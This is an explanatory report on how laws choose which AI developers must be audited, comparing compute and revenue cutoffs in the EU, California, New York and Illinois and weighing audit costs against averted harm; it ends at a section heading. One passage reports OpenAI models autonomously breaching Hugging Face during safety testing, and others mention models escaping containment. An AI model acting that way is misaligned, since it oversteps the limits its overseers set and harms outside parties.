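# Choosing audit triggers for AI systems and testing whether they predict harm

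## What an audit trigger is and which laws use one

An audit trigger is a rule that determines which AI systems or companies must be audited, and when. An audit here means an examination of an AI system or its developer, against stated criteria, by someone independent of the people who built the system. The European Union and three US states have laws that impose special duties on developers of the most powerful AI models. All four laws identify these models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an independent auditor, starting in 2028. The other laws require developers to notify an authority, publish documents or test their own models.

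Tax offices use the same kind of rule. Suppose an office receives 10,000 returns from small businesses and has enough inspectors to examine 200. It wants to find owners who hide income. Returns don't show hidden income, but they do show what share of turnover the owner claims as expenses. Owners who hide income usually still deduct their costs, which raises that share, so the office makes it a rule to inspect every return with expenses above 80% of turnover. The inspection is the audit, and the rule is the trigger. The expense share is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the office uses in place of a risk it cannot measure directly. The 80% is the cutoff, the value above which the trigger applies.

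This rule will make mistakes. A restaurant owner who has a bad year and honestly spends 85% of turnover on rent and food will get an inspector anyway, which is a false alarm. A plumber who leaves his cash jobs off the books, along with the materials he bought for them, reports expenses of 60% and isn't inspected, which is a miss. If the office lowers the cutoff to 70%, it will probably catch a few more cheats and bother more honest restaurant owners, and it might flag more returns than its inspectors can open. It still won't catch the plumber, because his expenses are an ordinary share of his turnover. To find him, the office needs a different proxy.

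Nobody can directly measure the risk that an AI model will, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, but the developer can count the compute used to train it.

A tax office with unlimited inspectors could audit every return and would need no trigger, but AI auditors are scarce. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, that the state still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also observe that the frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. This makes it harder to find qualified auditors, who have to be independent of those companies. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting people who know frontier-model safety, and it bars any auditor with a financial interest in the developer. Both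 conditions seem sensible, but together they probably leave few candidates.

Audits also cost money. In Illinois the developer pays, and a fee that a company with half a billion dollars in revenue would hardly notice could seriously burden a startup. California's legislature had a similar worry about regulation in general, and one stated aim of its own frontier law was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

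### The cutoffs in current law

The EU's AI Act has the lower compute cutoff. *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a training run). The Commission can also designate a model below this cutoff, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

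The three American laws set the figure ten times higher, at 10^26, and add a test of company size. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are nearly identical on this point. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. New York originally used compute to define its large developers too, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure.

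| Law | Measure and cutoff | What crossing it requires | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, with adversarial testing; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model against theft and misuse | No |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents | No |
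| California SB 53, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | As in California | No |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on file with the state | No |
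| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | As in California | No |
| Illinois SB 315, large developers | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | As in New York, with the framework duty starting January 1, 2028 | Yes, every year from 2028 |

The 2026 revision of the EU Act left the cutoff in Article 51 at 10^25, according to the Service Desk's text, which consolidates the law as of July 27, 2026, including that year's Digital Omnibus amendments. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update of the number, which dates from 2023, that tens of models were about to exceed it, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The Commission can change the cutoff without a new law, because Article 51 directs it to amend the thresholds by delegated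 act, a regulation it adopts itself, whenever that is necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art".

The American figure is likely to have the same problem. A legal briefing on Mondaq from July 2026 put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful" and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, a fixed cutoff will cover many times more models within four years, even though no legislator decided that it should. The number of Illinois audits would grow more slowly, because the audit duty applies to companies and one company may have several models above the cutoff. There is no competing federal cutoff, because a recent executive order on frontier models leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

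### Notification, transparency and audit

In most of these laws a developer that crosses the cutoff owes the authorities information, and no outsider examines anything.

The lightest duty is to notify an authority that a model or company exists. In the EU, the provider of a model above the cutoff must notify the Commission. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, so the regulator learns almost nothing about the model from it. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and failing to file can cost them $1,000 a day in either state.

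Transparency duties go further, because they require the developer to publish information about its model. All three states require a report with each new frontier model that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the three laws define by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. They must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. This is not an audit requirement, because a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The main check on these disclosures is a ban on materially false or misleading statements, enforced by fines.

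The EU requires more than publication. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reports and cybersecurity. This testing may well find more than a compliance audit would, but it is not an audit in the sense used here because the provider itself is responsible for it.

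Illinois is the exception. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. It must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published, though it may require the auditor to review them at its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied", where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The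 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The fine for skipping the audit is at most $1 million the first time, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and at most $3 million after that.

The statute requires an audit of the developer's compliance with Section 10, which obliges the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The Mondaq briefing describes these audits more broadly than the statute does, as "examining model risks and mitigations". Section 10 lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the substance to the company. The audit would be more than a formality, because the auditor would have to look at the risk assessments to judge whether the developer had carried them out as promised. But a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still get a clean report. Whether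 the trigger picks out dangerous developers is therefore a separate question from whether the audit would find the danger.

The trigger also leaves gaps. Under the Illinois law, a startup with $400 million in revenue and a model well above 10^26 operations must produce a transparency report and incident reports, but does not need an audit. A giant company whose best model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under any of the three state laws, although the same model would be far above the EU's threshold. Either case would count as a miss only if the system turned out to be harmful. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day "pose significant catastrophic risk" and that further legislation may then be necessary.

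### California's rules for auditors

Two further California laws, both signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on September 9, 2026, regulate the people who perform audits but do not trigger audits themselves. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A covered audit is, roughly, one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must meet standards of independence; for instance, they may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

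The second law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes, creates a voluntary, higher grade of auditor. The same agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

A second briefing on Mondaq points out that neither law obliges a developer to hire any of these auditors. SB 813 offers an inducement instead. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. No one knows yet how much that will help a company in court. Newsom may want more than an inducement. On September 18 he signed an executive order that moved several of the deadlines up to 2027 and called for expert recommendations on whether verification organizations should check frontier companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.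 For now, California is building a supply of auditors but has no trigger that would require a frontier developer to use them. Illinois does have an audit trigger, though it has no registry of auditors.

### What a cutoff should achieve

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions so that "frontier model" still applies to models at the frontier. The department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and the views of interested parties. It must also weigh whether developers can tell before training that the rule will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible and give some idea of what legislators wanted from a cutoff, but none concerns whether models above it cause more harm than models below it.

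The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, one of the non-binding explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the EU's AI Act, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It also states that thresholds "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". A compute threshold can meet this standard only if more compute means more capability and more capability means more risk. The recital takes the connection between capability and risk as given, on the ground that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". In principle, anyone with a list of models, their training compute and a record of the harm they caused can test whether the 10^25 FLOP threshold is a strong predictor of risk.

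## Deciding which harm to catch and what an error costs

Before anyone can test whether an audit trigger predicts harm, they have to decide which harm to count. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent, a model that breaks out of its test environment and a chatbot that deepens some users' delusions are all dangerous, but for different reasons, so a measure that picks out one can easily miss the other two.

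### Kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labor market. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of the leading AI companies and use four categories: intentional misuse, unintended behavior, failures of information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The only entries that didn't fit any category involved systems that aren't frontier AI, such as self-driving cars, or harms that weren't very significant.

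To choose a trigger, it's enough to distinguish misuse, accidents (including loss of control) and small harms that add up when many people use a system. Model theft belongs mostly with misuse, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The damage from misuse depends mainly on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. One competent attacker can cause that damage, so the number of users is a nearly useless measure. The natural measure is a test of the dangerous capability, such as how well the model finds software vulnerabilities, and the natural thing to audit is the model together with its safeguards.

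Accidents can happen before a model has any users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A trigger that counted users would have missed this. The risk in such a case depends on how well the models can act on their own and how tightly the company confines them, and an auditor can judge the confinement only by examining the company. An Illinois auditor would at least have to look inside the company, because the state requires a developer's safety framework to address risks from internal use of its models, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

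For small harms, the scale of use matters most, and the number of users is the obvious measure of it. If a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, it harms 1,000 people, whether or not it runs on a frontier model. The audit should cover the product, or even a particular deployment, because the same model can be harmless in a tax program and harmful in a companion app for teenagers. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws don't cover emergent social phenomena, so it would be unfair to fault those laws' compute cutoff for missing them.

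### What to audit

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulators should focus on companies much more than on individual models or uses. Their sample trigger applies to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In one of their examples, a company has a highly capable autonomous agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model with that information. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is on its own, and an auditor who examined them separately could miss that. They also point to risks that aren't in any model, such as an employee sabotaging safety-critical systems or a foreign government stealing a badly guarded algorithm.

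Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the auditor's perspective, using the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor correctly assesses the part examined but misjudges the company as a whole. An auditor might find the flagship chatbot well controlled but miss an internal research model with far broader permissions. Or the company could give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, so the system in use would no longer be the one the auditor examined.

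This is a strong case for auditing companies when the concern is misuse or accidents. It's weaker for small harms, because these often arise at a hospital or an employer that licenses the model, and an audit of the developer wouldn't show what happens there. But rules about uses can become very broad. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have covered AI decisions that affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read it, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A trigger for deployments would need a much narrower list of uses.

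The trigger and the audit can apply to different units. In Illinois, a model's training compute helps trigger an audit of the whole company.

### Choosing a measure that fits

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sorts possible thresholds into four types and illustrates each with a rule from another field.

- **Developer:** properties of the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace-safety rules partially exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury records.
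- **Cost:** the resources that went into the model, including training compute. The analogy is the US Clean Air Act, which requires permits for plants that emit more than a set tonnage of pollutants.
- **Model:** what the model does in tests. Regulators similarly test children's products for lead, with a limit of 100 parts per million.
- **Impact:** how widely people use the model, and for what. The EU's Digital Services Act puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

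They advise starting from the regulation's aim and picking the family that matches it. A legislator who wants to shield startups should use headcount or revenue, one worried about misuse should use capability tests, and one worried about large-scale harm from adoption should use impact. None of these examples quite fits a model that does damage inside the company before release. Tests of how well a model acts on its own seem the closest match for that harm, perhaps combined with a company measure like research spending.

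Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending trigger counts only AI research, so it would avoid catching the huge firm, but it could still miss a developer that builds a powerful model cheaply.

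A measure can match the aim and still be impractical, so the California Report also considers when the quantity becomes known, whether anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. California's frontier law now calls for the state's Department of Technology to weigh much the same things. An earlier AI rule in New York illustrates why verification matters. It let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and met with "widespread null compliance".

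| Measure | When is it known? | Can anyone measure it? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Mostly; methods exist, but people disagree about what to count | In principle, through whoever operates the data center |
| Number of users | After release | Partly; a company can count users of its own product, but not of a model that anyone can download | Poorly; outsiders depend largely on the company's figures |
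| Capability tests | After training | Partly; experts disagree about which tests to trust | Yes, if they get enough access and time |

Compute does best on timing because a developer can learn that the rule will apply before it spends anything on training. This helps explain why legislators like it. But compute is harder to verify in practice than the table indicates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed existing regulation and found no independent technical mechanism for confirming the compute a developer reports.

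Learning information late is a bigger problem for some harms than for others. Emotional dependence builds up over months, so a regulator who learns the number of users after release can still act. If the danger is a weapon recipe in a model that anyone can download, the regulator learns that number too late.

Capability tests have the most direct connection to misuse, but they take time, and some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. A trigger that relies on these tests also gives developers a reason not to run them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a company could avoid regulation by not investigating its models' dangerous properties. A measure that takes less work could instead decide which models must be tested. Bommasani and colleagues think compute may work best as this initial filter, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing how models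 run after training, also accepts it as a "pre-screen".

The measures that are easiest to use may be the worst at predicting harm. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) writes that developers can measure compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while usage tracks risk well but is hard to measure. He finds no consensus among researchers about which to prefer.

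### When an audit is worth its cost

A regulator who has settled on a measure still needs a cutoff, and where to put it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a system has a chance p of causing a serious harm in the coming year, and the harm would cost L. Without an audit, the expected loss is p × L. An audit averts a share r of that loss, because the auditor finds some of the problems and the developer fixes some of what the auditor finds. The expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, but someone has to pay the audit's full cost, C. The audit is worth it if

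p × L > (1 − r) × p × L + C

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides leaves a simple rule:

**p × r × L > C**

Dividing by r × L gives the lowest chance of harm at which an audit pays, which is C / (r × L).

The chance of harm above which an audit pays for itself can vary widely, as two cases with illustrative numbers show. In both, the audit costs $2 million. In the first, the harm would cost $500 million, the threshold for a critical harm in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. If the audit averts a fifth of the expected loss, it pays for itself when the chance of harm is above $2 million / (0.2 × $500 million), or 2%. In the second, a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. Auditors have never seen such an event and may not know what to look for, so the audit is assumed to avert only a tenth of the expected loss. It then pays for itself when the chance of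 catastrophe is above $2 million / (0.1 × $100 billion), or 0.02%.

The cost of each error follows from the same numbers. A false alarm wastes $2 million. In the $500 million case, a miss allows $100 million in losses that an audit would have averted but saves the $2 million audit, so it costs $98 million, as much as 49 false alarms. In the $100 billion case, a miss costs as much as 4,999 false alarms. If the harm is large enough, a trigger can therefore pay for itself even when nearly every system it flags is a false alarm, though a legislator who judged it only by its false alarms would probably repeal it.

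All four inputs are uncertain, and $2 million is probably too low for a thorough audit of a large company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its AI capital spending into a common fund. That would be $10 million to $50 million per company, which the paper describes as roughly comparable to the average audit fee of an S&P 500 company. If an audit cost $20 million, the two cutoffs would rise to 20% and 0.2%.

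The full cost also includes staff time and delayed releases. Brundage and colleagues add that a startup without the capacity for even a light audit might never launch its product. In their scheme, the lightest audit takes a few weeks and covers one system, while the next level takes months and also covers the company's practices. A longer audit should raise both r and C, so a regulator has to weigh the additional averted loss against the additional cost. If the expected loss is $100 million, raising r from 0.10 to 0.15 justifies spending up to $5 million more.

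*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed method for estimating p and L. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Experts give a range for each number, and a computer simulation combines the ranges. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), expresses the result as expected annual economic damage, which can replace p × L in the rule when a harm may happen several times a year.

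This is more useful than a vague warning, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harms to check such estimates against, and they don't claim the method works for diffuse risks such as labor market disruption. It may also fail to show whether the chance of a catastrophe is above the 0.02% cutoff. If experts' estimates range from 0.005% to 0.5%, they fall on both sides of the cutoff, and narrowing that range with data would take records from thousands of systems.

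Harms from wide use are easier to handle, because p × L becomes the number of people harmed times the average loss. If the chatbot that harms 1,000 people a year costs each of them $50,000 on average, the expected loss is $50 million, and a $2 million audit is worth its cost if it prevents more than 4% of that loss.

An audit of one developer may also make others safer, a benefit the rule leaves out. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor who works with several companies can pass on what works. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that learning about the risks is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now. Both points favor auditing somewhat more than the rule implies.

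### Where an audit helps most

Because the rule includes r, the riskiest system isn't always the best one to audit. Suppose a company has released a powerful model for anyone to download, and it has a 4% chance of causing a $500 million harm. The expected loss is $20 million, but nobody can recall the copies, so an audit might avert only 5% of that loss, or $1 million. Another company runs a weaker model on its own servers, with a 2% chance of the same harm. This company can fix a problem within days, so an audit might avert 40% of the $10 million expected loss, or $4 million. If each audit costs $2 million, only the audit of the safer system averts more loss than it costs.

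An audit before release might have done far more good at the first company, so r depends partly on how early the trigger applies. This is another disadvantage of counting users. r also depends on what the auditor examines. A compliance audit like the one in Illinois may prevent very little harm if the company's framework is weak.

Ranking by risk alone may still be a decent shortcut. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that it would have prevented nearly as many injuries in American workplaces as ranking by how many injuries an inspection would avert. Ranking by risk may work less well for AI, because a developer's decision to let anyone download a model can remove most of the benefit of auditing it.

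## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute is appealing partly because anyone who knows a few facts about a training run can calculate it in either of two ways.

### Counting the operations

The parameter method starts from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

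**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

This works for a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token. For a model that uses only some of its parameters on each token, N is the number used per token.

The hardware method starts from the data center:

**C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization**

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 20% to 60%, because the chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives.

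*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the parameter method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A more detailed calculation that accounts for long training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

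The hardware method estimates compute from the chips used in training. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. If they ran for 70 days, or about 6 million seconds, at 40% utilization, they performed 4.0 × 10^25 operations. The 70 days and the 40% are assumptions, and utilization at either end of the usual range would give 2.0 or 5.9 × 10^25. All three estimates are above the EU's cutoff of 10^25 and below the American cutoff of 10^26.

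Across 23 models with enough public information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues advise regulators to require both figures and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An error of that size matters only for models near a cutoff, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates the model's training compute at between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether it crossed the American cutoff.

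### What belongs in the total

Both formulas are easiest to apply to a single training run, but few leading models come from just one. Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, then improve it in post-training, and they often use other models in the process. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to the model's current state.

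| Technique | What they would count |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task | The attempts and the updates |
| Synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated | Only the training on it, because other developers could reuse the text |
| Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" | The student's training and the cost of running the teacher, but not the teacher's own training |
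| Merging several versions of a model | The shared base once, plus the extra training of each version |
| Abandoned experiments | Nothing |

A training compute total for reinforcement learning could be almost meaningless if it leaves out the compute a system uses to make its attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

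The treatment of synthetic data is harder to reconcile with the law, because Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists generating it among the activities that count toward training compute. Epoch AI, in a joint article with policy writers at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

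When a model is trained by distillation, the choice of which operations to count can decide whether it crosses a compute cutoff. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Suppose a developer achieved something similar with a teacher trained on 2 × 10^26 operations. Training the student would take 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below even the EU's cutoff. But if the teacher had ten times as many parameters as the student, running it would take 20 operations (2 × 10) per student parameter for each token, on top of the 6 for training the student. Counting the teacher's operations would raise the total to 2.6 × 10^25, which is above the cutoff.

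Training compute is hard to track when models are modified after release. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that developers often continue training a model that someone else has released, so there may be no single company that knows the total compute used.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) avoids most of these problems by counting only pre-training. Heim and Koessler argue that research linking compute to performance covers pre-training, that developers fine-tune the same model too many times to measure each one, and that fine-tuning adds little compute, usually about 1% and rarely more than 14%. The last point is out of date. DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, and Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to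 five months. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which counts post-training. To limit paperwork, that study would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it.

### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler still make the best case for using compute as a trigger. They point out that it is available early, can be checked by outsiders, tracks capability, and is hard to game. A developer can make a model score badly on a test without making it less capable, but cutting compute without changing methods produces a weaker model.

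A compute cutoff also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 training run costs about $70 million in rented chips, more than most startups and universities can afford. This protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so the same run would cost about $35 million by late 2026 and less than $20 million by the end of 2028.

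The claim about outside checks is weaker, because Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators demand data from cloud companies. Regulators can compare a developer's hardware and parameter figures, and a tenfold gap would be suspicious. But a developer that falsified both consistently would pass this check.

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that it should serve only as a first filter. A crude measure should trigger light requirements, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU Act roughly follows this plan, since a provider whose model exceeds the cutoff may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

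The Illinois audit is a form of scrutiny, so the argument for using compute as a first filter probably applies to it. But Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for higher cutoffs, and an audit costs far more than a notice. Illinois uses the same compute cutoff for both and relies on the revenue test to narrow the group of developers.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a compute filter, regulators would need costly tests of dangerous capabilities on every new model, including thousands that almost certainly have none. Startups would suffer most. This is a good argument against scrapping compute cutoffs without a replacement, but it doesn't show that 10^25 or 10^26 is the right cutoff.

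### Hooker's objection and the reply

Hooker thinks compute cutoffs are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Small models keep outperforming larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters, and on one public leaderboard the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. She also finds that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 as a cutoff. Compute cutoffs also put two models that used the same compute in the same risk category, even if only one had safety training.

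The leaderboard evidence is less damaging than it looks because it compares parameters, not compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. Heim and Koessler add that better methods are general progress rather than a way to evade the rule, since a developer using them could still get a stronger model with more compute. According to Transformer, the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

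Both sides can be right, because their arguments apply to triggers with different purposes. Hooker shows that 10^25 doesn't mark a fixed level of ability for long, which is a serious problem for a rule meant to catch every model that can help with a task such as a cyberattack. The defenders' argument only requires the most capable new models to rank near the top in compute, which is enough for a trigger meant to catch a new danger when it first appears.

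Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a relative one and scrutinize the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by an index of several measures. Regulators would then know roughly how many models to expect each year. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would qualify, and if the index included capability tests, someone would have to run them on every model in the ranking.

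### From compute to harm

Recital 111 links compute to capability and capability to risk. Compute predicts harm only if more dangerous models also do more damage in practice. The evidence for each of these three links is weaker than for the one before it.

The link from compute to capability has the most support. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to past training runs. They relate compute to a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which larger runs had lower loss. Compute is also related to benchmark scores. When Epoch AI used these scores to estimate the compute of models for which it knew the true value, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is fairly small for a quantity that varies by many powers of ten, though Epoch AI only included relatively efficient models.

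Individual skills are harder to predict than average performance. Hooker notes that the ability to write code has improved fairly steadily over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically or appeared suddenly. A regulator worried about bioweapons cares about a few specific skills, so a good forecast of average performance may not help much.

Scaling laws don't show whether more capable models are more dangerous. The argument that they are rests mostly on reasoning: a more capable model can help with worse crimes, and people will rely on it for more important tasks. But Heim and Koessler acknowledge that more capable models can also be more accurate and harder to manipulate, which makes some failures less likely. They also acknowledge that there is no data to show which effect is larger.

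Whether a dangerous model does damage depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Some harms need very little capability. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten older Nvidia chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every campaign in the study. Puri didn't test whether the campaigns would succeed, but fraud of this kind clearly doesn't require a frontier model.

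Compute can be a weak predictor of harm even if the correlation is strong at each of the three steps between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 at each step, and each quantity depends only on the one before it. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and harm is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in harm. The 0.8 is invented, and it is probably too high for the two later steps.

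### Why compute predicts capability less well than it did

Even the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, as Puri acknowledges, and model size is only one factor in training compute. Still, a tenfold change is as large as the gap between the EU's compute cutoff and the American one.

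A regulator could handle improvements in pre-training alone by moving the cutoff from time to time. Post-training is harder to handle because an operation used there can add far more capability than one used in pre-training. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems at length. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

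Epoch AI isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, but DeepSeek's results also suggest that reinforcement learning can produce large gains with relatively little compute. Its R1-Zero model went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who adds the two kinds of compute together sees an increase of 20% and could easily miss the improvement in the model's abilities.

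Some of o1's improvement came from "thinking" for longer while it answers. This uses more inference-time compute, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers can also add tools after training, such as web search or a program for running code, and make the product much more capable without changing its training compute.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained on 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's cutoff, could then perform like one trained on 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. They suggest regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. They also expect the ranking of models to change less than their absolute abilities, because developers can improve large models in the same ways.

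That's plausible, and Epoch AI also expects new capabilities to keep appearing first among the models with the most compute. But it means compute is better for finding the leading models of a given year than for telling whether a particular model is dangerous.

### How many models are above the cutoffs

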